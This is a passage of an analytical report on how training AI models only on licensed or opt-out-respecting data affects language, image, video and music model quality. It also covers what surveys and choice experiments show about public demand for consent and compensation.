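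TinyComma, a weak open-licence model, is intended to be paired with a stronger model that may have memorised copyrighted text. At each token, the method in *Anchored Decoding* limits how far the stronger model's predictions can move from TinyComma's, which makes the pair less likely to reproduce a protected passage. A buyer who cares about consent still gains little, because most of the pair's ability comes from a model trained without consent.

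Comma is far behind the leading models of late 2026. It scored 14 points below Qwen3 8B on average, and that model was small even for 2025 and could run on a good home computer. The tests in the table are too easy to measure how much further ahead the leading models are. Those models now carry out long programming and research tasks, whereas Comma is a base model, which continues text and has not been further trained to follow instructions or work through a problem. No company could currently offer it as a substitute for a leading chatbot.

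### The data compliance gap

Respecting opt-outs is a much milder restriction. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the scraped data and an otherwise identical model trained without the sites that had opted out.

data compliance gap = score with all data − score with compliant data

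The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, disallowed any of about a dozen AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version of the dataset and gave both models ten tests. The "guessing" column below shows the score expected from random guessing, based on the number of answers each test offers. LAMBADA has no fixed options because it asks for the last word of a passage.

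| Test | Guessing | All data | Compliant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| ARC, easier half | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| ARC, harder half | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 |
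| **Average of all ten** | | **42.5** | **42.8** |
| **Average without Winogrande** | | **41.4** | **41.1** |

The compliant model scored 0.3 points higher on average. Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting opt-outs causes almost no loss of general knowledge.

This test is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where a model must pick which of two nouns a sentence refers to. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all the data leads by 0.3 points. There is no obvious reason why removing news and medical sites would make a model five points better at this task, and the model trained on all the data scored little better than chance on it.

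On three of the ten tests, Winogrande, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, at least one of the models scored close to what it would get by guessing. Two models that are both guessing will score about the same, however much restricting the data has weakened one of them. OpenBookQA also has only 500 questions, so its 1.4-point difference amounts to seven answers.

Differences as small as the 0.3-point gap in the other direction are probably noise. Fan and colleagues trained a third model after also removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut the data by about another 4%. Without Winogrande, it averaged 41.4, the same as the model trained on all the data, and losing more text is unlikely to have repaired the damage. The experiment makes a large loss in general knowledge unlikely at this scale, but a true gap of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed because the researchers trained each model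 only once.

### Where opt-outs seem to matter

Fan and colleagues found clearer losses in more specific kinds of knowledge. On Pinocchio, a set of questions about whether factual claims are true, the compliant model did worse in two categories: facts stored in tables and lists, and claims deliberately altered to fool a language model. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims. Both kinds of site often opt out.

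To test the effect on medicine with less computation, the researchers took a compliant model near the end of its training and finished the training twice. One run used more compliant data, and the other added back the excluded medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9.

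Adding back the excluded news sites or the mathematics and science sites had no consistent effect on tests of those subjects. Medicine may stand out partly because the excluded medical sites held much more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1.4 billion for mathematics and science and 1 billion for news. The medical results were also inconsistent at an earlier stage, when adding back the medical sites slightly lowered the PubMedQA score of a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

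A loss of one or two points in medicine would matter to a company building a tool for doctors. It would also be fairly easy to repair, because a handful of publishers own most of the missing text. A developer could respect every opt-out and negotiate licenses with those publishers, which would cost far less than licensing everything.

### Why the gap is so small

Much of what the excluded sites published remained in the compliant data. Fan and colleagues searched both versions for passages of 50 tokens that also appear on the New York Times website. They found them in 0.354% of documents in the full data and 0.267% in the compliant data, a drop of only about a quarter. Blogs and other news sites had republished the articles without opting out themselves.

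Copies left elsewhere in the data are a good explanation of why removing newspapers did so little damage, but they complicate the ethical appeal of the result. The experiment measured how much performance a model loses when its developer obeys robots.txt. Leaving out everything written by people who had refused would reduce performance further, and nobody knows by how much, because no program can reliably find every copy.

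The "all data" starting point also left out some text. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, so both versions lacked sites that had already blocked that archive's crawler, as well as pirated books and paywalled articles. The 8% consists of sites that refused later. A developer that ignored every refusal from the beginning would have had more text than either of Fan and colleagues' models, and the measured gap does not include any advantage from that extra text.

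Nearly all of the compliant text is ordinary copyrighted web text whose owners had posted no refusal. Fan and colleagues call it "fully open data" in their abstract, which readers could easily take to mean openly licensed. Their results therefore don't support the claim that models trained on openly licensed text perform as well as those trained on scraped text. The Comma experiments tested that claim and found a substantial loss in performance.

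The models' small size is probably the most important limitation. A model of 1.5 billion parameters can't absorb much detail, so removing detail from its training data has little effect. The researchers wrote 1,000 four-option questions about events covered in New York Times articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model, answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles. Leaving out a newspaper might make a visible difference to models that can learn such facts, or it might make none, because a large model can pick up the same facts from the many other places that report them.

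### Apertus, the largest case

The Swiss model Apertus shows that a developer can apply opt-outs at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. Like Fan and colleagues, the team used the opt-outs of January 2025. The two projects share several researchers, who had an interest in finding that compliance does little harm to a model's performance.

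A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. By that measure, the two approaches to permission are far apart:

| Model | Source of the data | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T | Open licences only | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3 8B | Not restricted to open licences | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
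| Apertus 70B | Scraped, opt-outs respected | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training Apertus 70B took about 75 times as much computation as training Comma. The Apertus team had no shortage of text, because a developer that removes only the sites whose owners object can still use more than nine tenths of the web.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests. A fully open model is one whose developers publish the data and code as well as the parameters. In some settings, Apertus beat models whose developers release only the parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative goes further on its *Apertus* website, calling the current models competitive with top open models of equal size. The initiative has since released version 1.5, which accepts images, handles longer documents and can do some reasoning before answering.

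Outside assessments are less favorable. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times and has some practical uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit how well it can compete.

Those weaknesses cannot be attributed to respecting opt-outs, because Apertus also differs from commercial models in its unusually wide range of languages, its filtering of toxic and personal material, and its publicly funded budget. It also uses a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when measuring the model's errors so that the model does not learn to recite whole passages. This largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of texts the model had seen 128 times. The team reports that the Goldfish objective did not reduce performance, but each of these differences could have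 had some effect. Isolating the effect of leaving out the opted-out sites would require training a second Apertus with those sites included.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

No such twin has been published for Apertus 70B or any leading commercial model. Training one would roughly double the cost of the project. Fan and colleagues' cheaper method could give an approximate answer, because the Apertus team has published intermediate versions of its models. A group with enough computing power could take one of these, finish its training with the excluded sites put back, and compare the result with the original. This would show how much a large model gains from training on those sites late in the process, but not how much it would have gained from training on them throughout.

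Small experiments are an uncertain guide to how much restricting the data weakens a language model. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the differences between most data sets grew as models got larger, which suggests that small tests tend to understate the harm from poorer data. But a small test can also make a data set look worse than it is. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine data sets at their smallest model size and fourth at their largest, 1.7 billion parameters. They caution against extending the results to much larger models.

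The experiments also provide little evidence about the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reward it for solving problems. A program can check the answer to a mathematical problem or run a piece of code without copying anyone's work, so a developer could do much of this training with permitted material. If later training contributes a growing share of what models can do, restricting the original text might reduce performance less. The loss might also persist, because a model has to perform fairly well in a subject before it can learn from practice. MixtureVitae's high scores on MMLU are a hint that practice material helps, but other models generated much of that material, and the developers of those models may not have had permission to use the text they trained them on.

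None of these experiments included text bought by contract, either. A large developer could combine the Common Pile with licensed newspapers, textbooks and forums, and commission writing on subjects that are still missing. A serious licensed-only language model would probably be trained on this kind of mix, and it should perform better than Comma, though how much better is unknown. Contracts would add recent news and professional knowledge, but Comma's largest deficit was in descriptions of ordinary life, which are the hardest kind of text to license.

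## What restricting the data costs image, video and music models

Stock libraries are full of pictures of ordinary life, which is hard to license as text. Photographers upload pictures of people cooking, commuting and walking dogs because advertisers buy them, and they add titles and keywords so that buyers can find them. An image generator learns from the pictures together with these words. Adobe's stock library holds hundreds of millions of licensed images, according to Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024). Record labels and video libraries have comparable collections, so a developer can get a lot of material from a few contracts.

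The libraries deliberately exclude some material. Adobe said its moderators keep out trademarks, recognizable characters and references to artists' names, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. A generator trained on such a library should struggle with requests for Spider-Man or the style of a living painter, which many users make. Scraped collections contain plenty of recognizable characters and artists' work. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 32.9% of the pictures used to train an early version of Stable Diffusion, more than 191 million, contain artwork.

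*Opt-In Art* also trained a generator almost entirely on photographs, then taught it individual art styles from a few examples each. A developer could therefore license a style from one willing artist without millions of paintings, but a user could add an unwilling artist's style just as easily.

### CommonCanvas against Stable Diffusion 2

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested how good an image generator could be if trained only on Creative Commons pictures. They started from a list of 100 million items on the photo-sharing site Flickr, downloaded the pictures again at high resolution, and dropped those whose licences forbid altered versions. That left 67 million pictures, of which 26 million allow commercial use. Stable Diffusion 2, the model they compared against, was trained on images from LAION-2B, a scraped collection of about two billion.

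The researchers first tested whether so few pictures would be enough by training models with Stable Diffusion 2's design on random samples of scraped pictures. Automatic quality scores were about the same with 10 million pictures as with 1.1 billion, and fell only when the sample shrank to one million. A shortage of data is therefore a much smaller problem here than for Comma, which had to be trained on the same text many times. The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion 2 is too small to benefit from more pictures, so the result may not hold for the much larger generators of 2026.

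The researchers then showed people two pictures made from the same prompt, one by Stable Diffusion 2 and one by a CommonCanvas model, and asked which they preferred.

| CommonCanvas model | Training pictures | Size of main network | Preferred to Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial | 26 million | Same | 37% |
| Small, non-commercial | 67 million | Same | 38% |
| Large, non-commercial | 67 million | Three times larger | No significant difference |

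The small models did clearly worse than the rival model, and more than doubling the number of pictures barely helped. To achieve the tie that Gokaslan and colleagues emphasise, the large model needed a network three times the size of its rival's and 41 million pictures whose licences rule out commercial use. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such works from the Common Pile, so the large non-commercial model isn't an open-licence model by their definition.

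CommonCanvas was weaker at faces, general photography and paintings. Its photographs could look "washy" and its paintings lacked detail, according to Jordan Meyer, who worked on a rival generator called Public Diffusion (interviewed in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*). The Flickr pictures it was trained on were also about a decade old, so it is unlikely to produce recent phones, fashions or celebrities.

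A photographer who licenses a photograph has no right to license a copyrighted character shown in it. CommonCanvas drew famous characters less often than Stable Diffusion 2 did, but a request for a teenage wizard with round glasses could still produce a likeness of Harry Potter. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got recognizable pictures of SpongeBob from a large CommonCanvas model by asking for him by name. The model probably learned such characters from Flickr users' photographs of toys, costumes and murals.

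### Captions from a scraped model

Only about 31% of the Flickr pictures came with text, often just a title or a web address, so Gokaslan and colleagues used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, to write a caption for each one. BLIP-2's developers had trained it on LAION-400M, a collection of scraped pictures and captions.

The researchers call this method "telephoning", after the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it to each other. BLIP-2 turns a picture of Snoopy into "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a generator trained on that caption learns to draw some other dog. The researchers argue that CommonCanvas never had access to the scraped pictures, and that copyright often doesn't protect phrases as short as a caption.

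This is a reasonable legal argument, but it doesn't make CommonCanvas a licensed-only model. Although the generator's training pictures were openly licensed, BLIP-2 learned to describe pictures from millions of images whose owners weren't asked for permission. CommonCanvas also uses OpenCLIP, a text encoder trained on LAION data. Either model would disqualify the complete system under Fairly Trained's rules on third-party models and synthetic data.

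Paying people to write the captions would avoid the problem and is feasible. At an assumed 10 cents each, captioning all 67 million pictures would cost $6.7 million. BLIP-2 captioned the Flickr collection in about 1,120 hours on a single graphics processor, which might cost a few thousand dollars to rent. Academic researchers will nearly always choose the model, while a company that sells its product as ethical could afford human captions.

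Machine-written captions can also name artists who did not make the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which presents a collection of captioned public domain pictures, warns of this "style leakage". The captioning model might attach a living artist's name to an old painting in a similar style. A generator would then respond to that name and give the impression that it had trained on the artist's work. The team tried to prevent this by removing the names of artists who were still alive after 1954, using a list of artists associated with the image generator Midjourney.

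Companies with licensed pictures may have the same problem. Bria says on its model page that FIBO was "trained exclusively on licensed data", and it trained the model on structured captions that can run to 1,000 words or more. Photographers don't write captions that long, so another model presumably wrote them. A buyer who cares about consent would need to know which model that was and what data it was trained on.

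### What the developers disclose

Most commercial developers name the kind of source they used but don't publish a list of works.

| Model | What the developer says it used | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly (images and video) | Adobe Stock, openly licensed and public domain works | The size of the data set and the share from each source |
| Getty Images' generator | Getty's own creative library, without its news pictures | Which pictures |
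| Bria FIBO (images) | Pictures licensed from stock libraries and other suppliers | Which pictures, and who or what wrote the captions |
| Moonvalley's Marey (video) | Licensed footage | Which footage, and on what terms |
| Stable Audio Open (sound) | 486,492 Creative Commons recordings | Whether every uploader held the rights |
| Suno v6 (music) | Catalogues of partner labels, plus data on users' preferences | Which artists agreed |

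Adobe widened its training data as it moved into video. Adobe (2024) announced that video contributors would share in that year's Firefly bonus for the first time, alongside photographers and illustrators.

Getty chose to limit what its model can do by leaving out its news pictures, which include most of its pictures of politicians and film stars, because it didn't want customers to generate fake photographs of them. Stability AI's Stable Audio Open is more limited. Nearly all of its training recordings come from Freesound, which has many sound effects and field recordings, and a few come from the Free Music Archive. Stability AI acknowledges that the model is better at sound effects than at music and can't produce realistic singing.

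### AI-generated pictures in Firefly's data

Adobe contrasted Firefly with Midjourney, whose developer had scraped the web. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on pictures that contributors had made with Midjourney and other generators and uploaded to Adobe Stock. Adobe had not made this clear in its many presentations about Firefly's training data. According to iMore's *The Firefly generative AI was fed Midjourney images to help it learn*, an Adobe employee had written that these pictures improved the training data and that the company had decided to keep them for the commercial version.

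Adobe replied that AI-generated pictures made up only about 5% of the images it had used, Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. It also said they had gone through the same moderation as other submissions. Adobe hasn't published the size of the training set, but 5% of even 100 million images would be five million.

The moderation may not have worked as described either. Creative Bloq reproduced a social media post saying that many AI-generated pictures in Adobe Stock still carried artists' names from the original prompts. Some of those artists were suing Stability AI at the time.

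Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who works on copyright and advertising law, thought the AI-generated pictures in Firefly's training data probably didn't make it less safe for commercial use, but did undermine the idea that it was unique (quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024)). That seems right, because customers who worry about lawsuits have lost little. Those who chose Firefly because Adobe had permission have more reason to complain, since Midjourney's developer didn't ask the artists whose work shaped those pictures. The pictures also complicate quality comparisons, because some of Firefly's ability may come from models trained on scraped data.

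In November 2026, Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* reported that the Firefly app offers models from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and others alongside Adobe's own. Adobe's statements about training data don't apply to the other companies' models, and the article argues that users need a much clearer warning when they generate a picture.

### Image rankings in September 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs blind comparisons. People see or hear two results for the same prompt without knowing which models made them, and choose one. The company turns the votes into Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between two scores gives the expected share of wins:

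share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − own score) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models in late September 2026. The table shows the top-ranked model, along with Bria's three models and some others for comparison. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to each model's score.

| Model | Released | Rank | Score | Expected wins against the leader |
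|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1 | 1195 | – |
| FLUX.2 [klein] Base 9B | January 2026 | 98 | 902 | 16% |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | 102 | 890 | 15% |
| **Bria's main model, evidently FIBO** | October 2025 | 111 | 880 | 14% |
| Midjourney v7 Alpha | April 2025 | 112 | 878 | 14% |
| **Bria FIBO Lite** | November 2025 | 135 | 826 | 11% |
| **Bria 3.2** | July 2025 | 159 | 704 | 6% |
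| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 161 | 677 | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 162 | 548 | 2% |

FIBO was roughly level with the best models of August 2024, so it was about 14 months behind when it came out. That is a significant disadvantage, but much smaller than Comma's among language models. FIBO also matched a version of Midjourney that many people were happy to use in 2025. The ranking also shows that matching Stable Diffusion 2, as CommonCanvas did, now means little.

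A blind vote may undervalue FIBO for the work Bria designed it to do. Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Bria, argue in *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* that most generators fill in missing details according to average taste, which limits precision for professionals. Comparing two attractive pictures doesn't test whether a designer can change the lighting without changing anything else. But Bria's customers presumably also want attractive pictures. In a separate 2026 ranking for editing existing pictures, Bria's FIBO Edit came 63rd, level with a FLUX model from May 2025 (Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*).

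Bria released FIBO 1.5 in August 2026, with more realistic textures. It published the results of 247 blind comparisons, but only with the original FIBO, so they don't show how far the new version has closed the gap with competitors. The September ranking, which is the best public evidence on quality, doesn't include the generators from Adobe and Getty, the two companies with the largest stock libraries of their own.

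### Video and music

The evidence on video is thinner. Neither Marey nor Firefly appeared on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* on June 16, 2026, or among the top five models in the company's ranking of silent video. A model may be missing because nobody submitted it or because it doesn't produce sound, so this doesn't show that they are poor.

Music provides the strongest evidence that a developer can license its data and still lead. Suno, which admitted scraping the music for its early models, released v6 on September 9, 2026. It trained the new models from scratch on catalogues from Warner, BMG and Believe, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Suno is retiring all its earlier models, as it promised in its settlement with Warner (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models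 trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026).

On November 3, 2026, v6 ranked first among 13 models for songs with vocals, with 1144 points, and the smaller v6-mini came second with 1132 (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*). The best competitor, Mureka V9.5, had 1102, so v6 would beat it in about 56% of comparisons. Google's best model, Lyria 3.5, had 1051. Stable Audio Open isn't in the ranking.

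Suno hasn't published enough detail to show whether v6 is a licensed-only model. The German trade magazine MusikWoche reported that it is supposed to use only licensed data (Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten*). But ArtistDirect adds that Suno combined the catalogues with data on users' preferences. If these are records of which songs people liked, they probably describe the output of earlier models, which Suno had trained on scraped music. Suno would then have improved a licensed model with data from unlicensed ones, which a start-up that had asked permission from the beginning wouldn't have.

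It is also unclear whether v6 is better or worse than it would have been with scraped music. Suno's previous model, V5.5, nearly tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* on September 23. But that ranking covered only music without vocals, and Artificial Analysis changed its statistical method in October, so the scores aren't comparable. Suno remained near the top after changing its data, but better methods may have made up for some loss of quality.

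### How much of the gap is due to data

Licensing can't fully explain FIBO's low rank. FIBO scored 176 points more than Bria 3.2, which was released three months earlier under the same policy on permission. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [max] scored 1021, 228 points more than its FLUX.2 [klein] Base 4B, although the company presumably had much the same data available for both. Model size, computing budget and training methods can therefore produce gaps as large as many that people might blame on licensing.

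Comparing models of similar size is more informative. FIBO has 8 billion parameters and scored 22 points less than FLUX.2 [klein] Base 9B, so it would win about 47% of the time against that model. Against the standard version, which scored 941, it would win about 41% of the time. Both FLUX models came out three months after FIBO, and neither company has published its full training budget, so the remaining difference doesn't isolate the effect of licensing on quality either.

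The small CommonCanvas models come closer to a controlled test, because they share Stable Diffusion 2's design and text encoder. They won 37% or 38% of comparisons, which corresponds to a deficit of about 90 Elo points. Some of that deficit may come from the captions. When Gokaslan and colleagues replaced the captions on scraped pictures with machine-written ones, their model did worse on prompts written in the style of web captions, though not on prompts written by people. Stability AI may also have trained Stable Diffusion 2 for longer.

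The large CommonCanvas model should be compared with Stable Diffusion XL rather than Stable Diffusion 2, because it uses Stable Diffusion XL's main network. Stable Diffusion XL scored 129 points more than Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the September ranking, which means it would win about two thirds of the time. A model that only ties with Stable Diffusion 2 would probably lose to Stable Diffusion XL by a similar margin. This is a rough estimate, since Stable Diffusion XL had other improvements besides its size, but it suggests that restricting the data still lowered quality and that the larger network masked this in the comparison with Stable Diffusion 2.

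*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on a different restriction. Three of the four researchers work at Adobe, and the fourth did the work as an intern there. They trained image generators of the same design on either all 1,000 categories of ImageNet or only its 131 categories of dogs and similar animals, then tested how well each model drew those animals. FID measures the statistical difference between generated pictures and real ones, so lower is better. The other score measures how well a picture matches the whole prompt.

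| Design and training data | FID | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, all categories | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Older design, dogs only | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Newer design, all categories | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| Newer design, dogs only | 8.23 | 0.63 |

Pictures of garbage trucks and beetles made the models better at drawing dogs, probably because the models learned about light, backgrounds and camera angles from them. A model trained without film stills and paintings may similarly be worse at drawing other subjects, not just the characters in them. But the dogs-only models were trained without 869 of 1,000 categories, whereas a stock library covers nearly every kind of object and setting. The experiment shows how a loss could occur but gives little indication of how large it would be for Firefly.

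Sundara Rajan and colleagues also propose a way to recover most of the lost quality. Their model learns unwanted subjects, such as weapons or copyrighted characters, in a separate part of the network, which the developer removes before use. With the older design, this lowered FID to 8.35. The method could help a company avoid generating characters it has no right to sell, but it wouldn't satisfy an artist who objects to training, because the model still trains on the artist's pictures.

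No published experiment has trained the same large image generator twice, once on a stock library and once on scraped pictures, with equal budgets and equally good captions. Adobe and Getty have the pictures to train the licensed version, but neither has an obvious reason to pay for a scraped version that might beat its own product. Video and music lack even a small comparison like CommonCanvas. Suno could cheaply provide one for music by publishing blind comparisons between v6 and V5.5, although v6's newer methods would make it hard to isolate the effect of the data.

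## What people say they value in surveys and experiments

A licensed-only model that is slightly worse or more expensive than its rivals can still sell if enough customers care where its training data came from. Researchers have mostly studied whether people care by asking them in polls or by inferring it from the choices they make in hypothetical purchases.

### How a choice experiment works

People can tell a pollster that artists deserve payment without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, or conjoint study, they have to weigh that view against other things they want. Each participant sees a few products that differ in price and several other features, and picks one or none. After many rounds with different combinations, researchers estimate from these choices how much people value each feature.

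Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, ran two of these experiments. In the first, 200 people imagined shopping for a T-shirt with an AI-generated design, at prices from $9.99 to $19.99. Each design showed one of three characters, drawn either in the style of one of four artists or in no particular style. The statistical model gives each shirt a value and converts the difference between two values into a probability:

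value = value of the character + value of the style − 0.15 × price in dollars

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(value of B − value of A))

The style of Alphonse Mucha, the Czech poster artist, had an average value of 1.16. If two shirts showed the same character at the same price and only one was in Mucha's style, the average participant would choose that one about 76% of the time. Each extra dollar on its price takes away 0.15, so the advantage disappears once it costs this much more:

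1.16 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $7.70

Wang and colleagues report this amount, called willingness to pay, as $7.52 because they worked from unrounded figures. The style of the photographer Ansel Adams was worth $3.44, while the estimates for the other two artists were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Paying the artist

In the second experiment, 168 people chose between pieces of AI-generated wall art that varied in subject, style, print material and price ($14.99 to $49.99). Each piece came with one of four statements about the artist's compensation, which the researchers had explained in detail beforehand. The table compares three of these statements with the fourth, "no compensation".

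| Statement about the artist | Value compared with no compensation | Closest real arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a percentage of each sale | Positive, and the highest | A revenue share, as in GEMA's proposed licence |
| Got a flat fee for the AI to learn the style | Positive, but not distinguishable from zero | Most contracts with publishers and libraries |
| No artist's style used by the AI | Positive | A data set that leaves out recognisable artists |

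This result is awkward for companies that license their data, because most pay something like the flat fee, as the buyer of the HarperCollins books did. Customers may still value flat fees, though. The estimate was positive, and with only 168 participants a modest preference could easily have gone undetected.

People liked the royalty best, but it is also the hardest option to provide. It is feasible when a user names an artist, and Wang and colleagues found an artist's name in 45.7% of about 1.5 million distinct user prompts to Stable Diffusion. When a user asks for a draft of an email, however, nothing in the request indicates whom to pay.

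The experiment tested compensation, not consent. The promise to use no artist's style comes closest to respecting an artist's refusal, but it would also rule out a model trained on the work of artists who had consented.

Wang and colleagues conclude that sellers could pass at least part of the cost of paying artists on to their customers. Their experiment probably makes this look easier than it would be, because participants didn't spend any money and every picture came with a statement about compensation. A real competitor wouldn't print "no compensation" on its product. People also buy wall art for its style, so they are already thinking about the artist, whereas someone who pays for an AI subscription to summarise meetings has less reason to think about the people who wrote the training text.

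Participants also answered ordinary survey questions, and 87% agreed that an artist should be "fairly compensated" if an AI uses their style. The word "fairly" makes that statement hard to disagree with, so this figure is much less informative than the choices between pictures.

### Other ethical features of AI products

Choice experiments on AI assistants are closer to the products most people use, but they tested different ethical features. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, asked people in Germany to choose between personal assistants. Respondents hardly cared how much energy an assistant used. They valued an assistant that could explain its decisions, but a small extra cost cancelled out that value. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand is unlikely to produce environmentally sustainable AI and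 that regulation is needed.

Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a similar result on energy from a choice experiment, in which participants cared more about transparency than about performance or sustainability.

Both results may arise because an explanation helps the person using the assistant, while saving energy mostly helps other people. Consent to training is more like saving energy in this respect, since it mainly benefits a stranger. Buyers may still care more about consent than about energy, because a particular artist is easier to sympathise with than the climate, and Wang and colleagues' participants did put some value on paying an artist.

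A 2025 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, looks more encouraging for companies that want to use trust as a selling point. Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues asked 3,524 American consumers to rate their technology providers on innovation and on how responsibly the providers handle data. Those who gave high ratings on both spent 62% more a year on devices, and 26% more a month on digital services, than those who gave low ratings on both.

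The survey asked how companies protect a customer's own data, how clearly they explain what they collect, and how much control they offer. It did not ask about consent to training. The difference in spending is also only a correlation. People who can afford better devices probably spend more and are happier with what they bought, and the comparison mixes the effect of responsibility with that of innovation. It is more informative to look at the 8% of respondents who rated their providers well on data but not on innovation, who also spent more than the lowest group. But there were fewer than 300 of them, and they too may differ in income or enthusiasm for technology.

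### What the public says about permission

Most people polled on the subject disapprove of training without permission. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Among 212 members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Among 76 people who research or develop AI, 64% said no and 31% said yes. The researchers suggest that practitioners see licensing as a burden on their work and may gain financially from faster progress. Participants came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange site, so the exact percentages may not hold for the wider population.

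Larger polls have found similar views, but organisations with an interest in the answer paid for many of them. The music streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. 73% called it unethical for AI companies to generate music from copyrighted material without the original artist's clear approval, and 65% said companies shouldn't be allowed to train music models on copyrighted material. The second statement doesn't mention permission, so some who agreed with it might accept a licensed model, while others might want no AI music at all.

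Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, paid for a poll of 1,524 people in October 2026. ARIA reports in *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* that 78% would keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some companies then chose not to train their models in Australia, while 9% would change it. Even among the third of respondents who wanted companies to train there, 71% would keep the rule.

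This is better evidence than a question that mentions no downside, but the downside may not have felt real to the people answering. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports that many participants in Australian focus groups struggled to see why it matters where a company trains its model.

Two British polls show how much answers depend on the question asked. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults, commissioned by Cambridge. In it, 67% would make companies pay creators for content used in training and 9% would not, a margin of 58 points. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports a poll for a trade group of technology companies. Voters supported letting AI models "learn from publicly available online content" by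 a margin of 14 points, and the margin was 37 points among people who use AI.

The publisher's question was about payment, and the trade group's summary of its question mentions neither payment nor permission. Someone who thinks AI companies should be free to use the web but should pay for it could consistently answer yes to both questions. These polls therefore support compensation much more firmly than a right of refusal, although the Australian poll included a direct question about refusal, and 74% said creators should be able to decide whether their work is used.

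The British government's consultation on copyright and AI produced an even more lopsided result. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* notes that 88% of those who used the online form wanted to require licences in all cases. This is not a reliable measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to take part and the subject attracts those whose income depends on it. More than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 total responses were based on template letters.

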